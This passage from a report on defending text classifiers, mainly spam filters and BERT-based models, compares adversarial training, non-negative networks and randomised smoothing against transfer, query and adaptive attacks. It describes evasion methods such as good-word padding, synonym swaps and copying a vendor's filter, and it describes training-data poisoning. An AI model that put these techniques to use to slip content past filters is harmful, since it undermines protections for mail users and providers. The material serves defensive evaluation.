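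Those were query attacks. The best measure of transfer comes from SEP-Attack. Training BERT on texts from the HotFlip attack helped against SEP-Attack much more on news than on long film reviews.

A developer worried about transfer can craft the training texts on several source models, an approach image researchers call ensemble adversarial training. An outside attacker will send texts that exploit weaknesses common to many models, but attacking only the defended model reveals weaknesses peculiar to it. For text, the word swaps that Yuan and colleagues mined from six models would be an easy starting point, since applying them requires no further search. The HotFlip experiment used only one kind of training text, so its result doesn't show how much this variety would add.

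The developer also has to check that each altered text's label is still correct. Otherwise the model may learn, for example, to treat "mediocre" as praise.

Regular retraining updates a filter using real attacks from spammers. It restored Lowd and Meek's filters after attacks with a fixed list of good words, but it also gives spammers a way to influence the filter. NIST describes an attack by Nelson and colleagues in which the attacker sends spam full of words from legitimate mail. Once the filter trains on these messages, it treats the words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. As a safeguard, Nelson and colleagues proposed leaving out any training message that makes the filter less accurate.

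### A filter that ignores good words

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, stop good word attacks by not allowing negative weights. The filter blocks a message if:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ threshold, with every w ≥ 0

The spam filter scores a message by adding the weights of the words that occur in it, counting each word once. During training, the program resets any negative weight to zero after each update. Words like "prize" can still raise the score, but a spammer can't lower it by adding words like "meeting".

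Fleshman and colleagues tested the idea with logistic regression on two public email collections. They gave the attacker full access to the filter's weights. The table shows how many added words it took to get every spam message through, and how the filters performed on ordinary mail.

| Collection and filter | Words needed | Accuracy | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006, normal | 7 | 96.5% | 99.3% |
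| TREC 2006, non-negative | impossible | 82.6% | 82.0% |
| TREC 2007, normal | 4 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| TREC 2007, non-negative | impossible | 93.6% | 94.0% |

The non-negative filters also blocked much more legitimate mail. If the test messages had the same mix of spam and legitimate mail as the full collections, the paper's figures imply that the filters blocked about 15% of legitimate mail in the first collection and 7% in the second. With these filters, the names of colleagues can't offset the word "prize" in a real message about a prize draw at work. Few mail providers could accept such losses unless the filter was only one of several checks.

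Fleshman and colleagues suggest running a normal model most of the time and switching to the non-negative one during an attack. However, it is difficult to know when an attack is under way. According to NIST, detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly.

The protection also depends on how the filter reads a message. A filter that divides word counts by the message's length would still give padded spam a lower score, and one that reads only the first 32 word pieces might never reach the spam. Even if a filter avoids both problems, a spammer can still lower the score by removing a suspicious word, for example by replacing "prize" with "award" or misspelling it.

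### Guarantees against changed words

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier and can guarantee that a small edit to a text won't change the result. It makes many randomly altered copies of the text, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. A small edit changes the mix of copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, make the copies by replacing words at random with related ones. Two synonyms have similar lists of possible replacements, so swapping one for the other before the vote makes little difference. The guarantee holds if:

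g(y) − g(z) > 2q, where q = 1 − (o₁ × o₂ × …)

Here g(y) is the share of copies given the correct label, and g(z) is the share given the next most common label. Each o is the smallest overlap between a word's list and the list of any of its synonyms.

Suppose the classifier labels 90% of the copies of a review negative and 10% positive, a lead of 0.8. If two words have overlaps of 0.9 and 0.8 and all the others have an overlap of 1, then q is 0.28. Twice that is 0.56, which is less than the lead, so no permitted swap can change the result. A third word with an overlap of 0.8 raises 2q to about 0.85, which is more than the lead, so the method can no longer rule out a successful attack, though there may not be one.

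Longer replacement lists increase the overlap but obscure the text's meaning. With a CNN on IMDB reviews, lists of up to 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on ordinary text and guaranteed the correct label for 65.6% of reviews. With up to 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With up to 1,000 words, they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%.

Using BERT, Ye and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 87.35% of IMDB reviews, even if an attacker replaced every word that had a synonym. On Amazon reviews, their method guaranteed only 24.92%, compared with at most 14% for earlier methods.

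The guarantee covers only swaps in a fixed table of synonyms, and an attacker can use synonyms that aren't in the table. It also assumes that every swap in the table preserves the meaning. If the table pairs "average" with "mediocre", a classifier that meets the guarantee may have to give both versions of a review the same label, even when a reader would label them differently.

A newer method, AdaptDel, needs no synonym table. It deletes most of the words at random before each vote, and its guarantee covers any words that an attacker adds, removes or replaces. Suppose it deletes each word with 90% probability and a spammer replaces three words. All three replacements disappear from 73% of the copies (0.9³), leaving text that could equally have come from the original message, so the attack can change at most 27% of the votes. Seven replacements could change 52%, so at this deletion rate even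 a unanimous vote is safe only against up to six replacements.

Huang and colleagues get stronger guarantees for long messages by deleting a larger share of the words in them. The table shows results for the version that also tunes the deletion rate to each range of lengths. The last column is the average number of word changes the guarantee covers, where texts the classifier mislabelled count as zero.

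| Texts | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Word changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin emails | 98.0% | 96.9% | 12.4 |
| IMDB reviews | 93.5% | 88.1% | 2.8 |
| Yelp reviews, five grades | 69.3% | 56.2% | 0.8 |

The spam result is good. The defence lowers accuracy by about one point and covers most attacks that change a handful of words, but not a 400-word hidden story or a complete rewrite. The guarantees for reviews are much weaker, though a strong one wouldn't make sense, because adding "not" can reverse a review's meaning.

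In direct attacks with TextFooler, the simpler version of AdaptDel had an accuracy of 94% on spam and 48.5% on IMDB reviews, compared with 51% and 10% for FreeLB. This advantage could be smaller against transferred texts because its randomness, like SHIELD's, mainly hinders attackers who rely on the target's answers.

The main practical obstacle is computing time. Each vote took 1,000 runs of the model, and calculating the guarantee took another 4,000. The two steps together took about two to four seconds per email on a powerful graphics processor. At the lower figure, voting on the 2.37 million loan emails that Microsoft counted on the busiest day, without calculating any guarantees, would occupy one such processor for about ten days.

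*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts smoothing to large language models. A language model first picks out the most important words, and *CluCERT* makes copies of this shortened text by swapping in synonyms. It then groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group and takes a vote. Discarding the stray copies makes the majority larger, which strengthens the guarantee. But the protection is weaker than it first appears, because the guarantee applies to the shortened text. An attacker edits the full message, and a change there might alter which words the language model picks.

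### Does it help to keep the filter secret?

Keeping a model secret prevents an attacker from computing its gradients, but transfer attacks don't need them. NIST reports that researchers evaded the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a copy of its model and using what they learned to attack the real system.

Query limits help against attackers who need hundreds of answers per message. They do little against SEP-Attack, which needs ten submissions, and nothing against an attacker who makes only one. A limit can make it harder to train a copy of the filter, but it would have to be very strict. Wang and colleagues trained their source model for emotion classifiers with only 50 texts. A spammer can also get around a limit by spreading the queries over many accounts.

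Unusual tokenisation helps when the attacker crafts text on models that tokenise differently. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, texts crafted on word-based models fooled character-based models only about half as often as they fooled other word-based ones. The attacker can remove much of this advantage by adding a character-based model to the ensemble used to craft the text. Character-based tokenisation also doesn't protect a model from direct attack.

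Training mail may be a better thing to keep secret, since little spam got through when Na and colleagues developed their attack on one public collection and used it against a BERT filter trained on another. The difference in data may explain only part of that result. But a large provider has mail that no outsider can collect, and keeping it private doesn't make the filter less accurate.

NIST cites research by Demontis and colleagues, who found that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the attacker's source model is. A provider controls only the target's vulnerability, so secrecy is best used to supplement a stronger filter.

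### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can look strong only because the test attack was designed for an undefended model. An attacker who knows that a filter removes invisible characters will stop using them. If the filter corrects spelling, the attacker can run a similar corrector and choose typos that it turns into the wrong word. To adapt a transfer attack in this way, the attacker only has to add the defence to the source model.

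Many published defences have failed against attacks designed specifically for them. NIST describes one study in which attacks got past ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and another in which 13 defences each failed against an attack designed for it. NIST recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it. The paraphrasing defence corrected about a quarter of rewritten spam, but the attacker had not prepared for it, so it might do worse against one who had.

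Transfer attacks are useful for testing defences. Some defences only make a model's gradients uninformative, which stops attacks that rely on gradients but leaves the model's mistakes in place. Texts crafted on an undefended copy of the model can reveal those mistakes. Fleshman and colleagues ran this check on an image version of their network, and only about 1% of the transferred attacks succeeded. But they acknowledge that stronger direct attacks defeat the image version, so passing a transfer test isn't enough to show that a defence works.

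Besides adversarial training, NIST considers randomised smoothing and formal verification the most promising defences. Formal verification proves properties of a network mathematically, but it requires too much computation for large models. All three have drawbacks, so NIST recommends comparing defences on both accuracy and robustness. A mail provider would need to know how much spam a filter misses, how much legitimate mail it blocks, and how both figures change when the attacker knows the defence.
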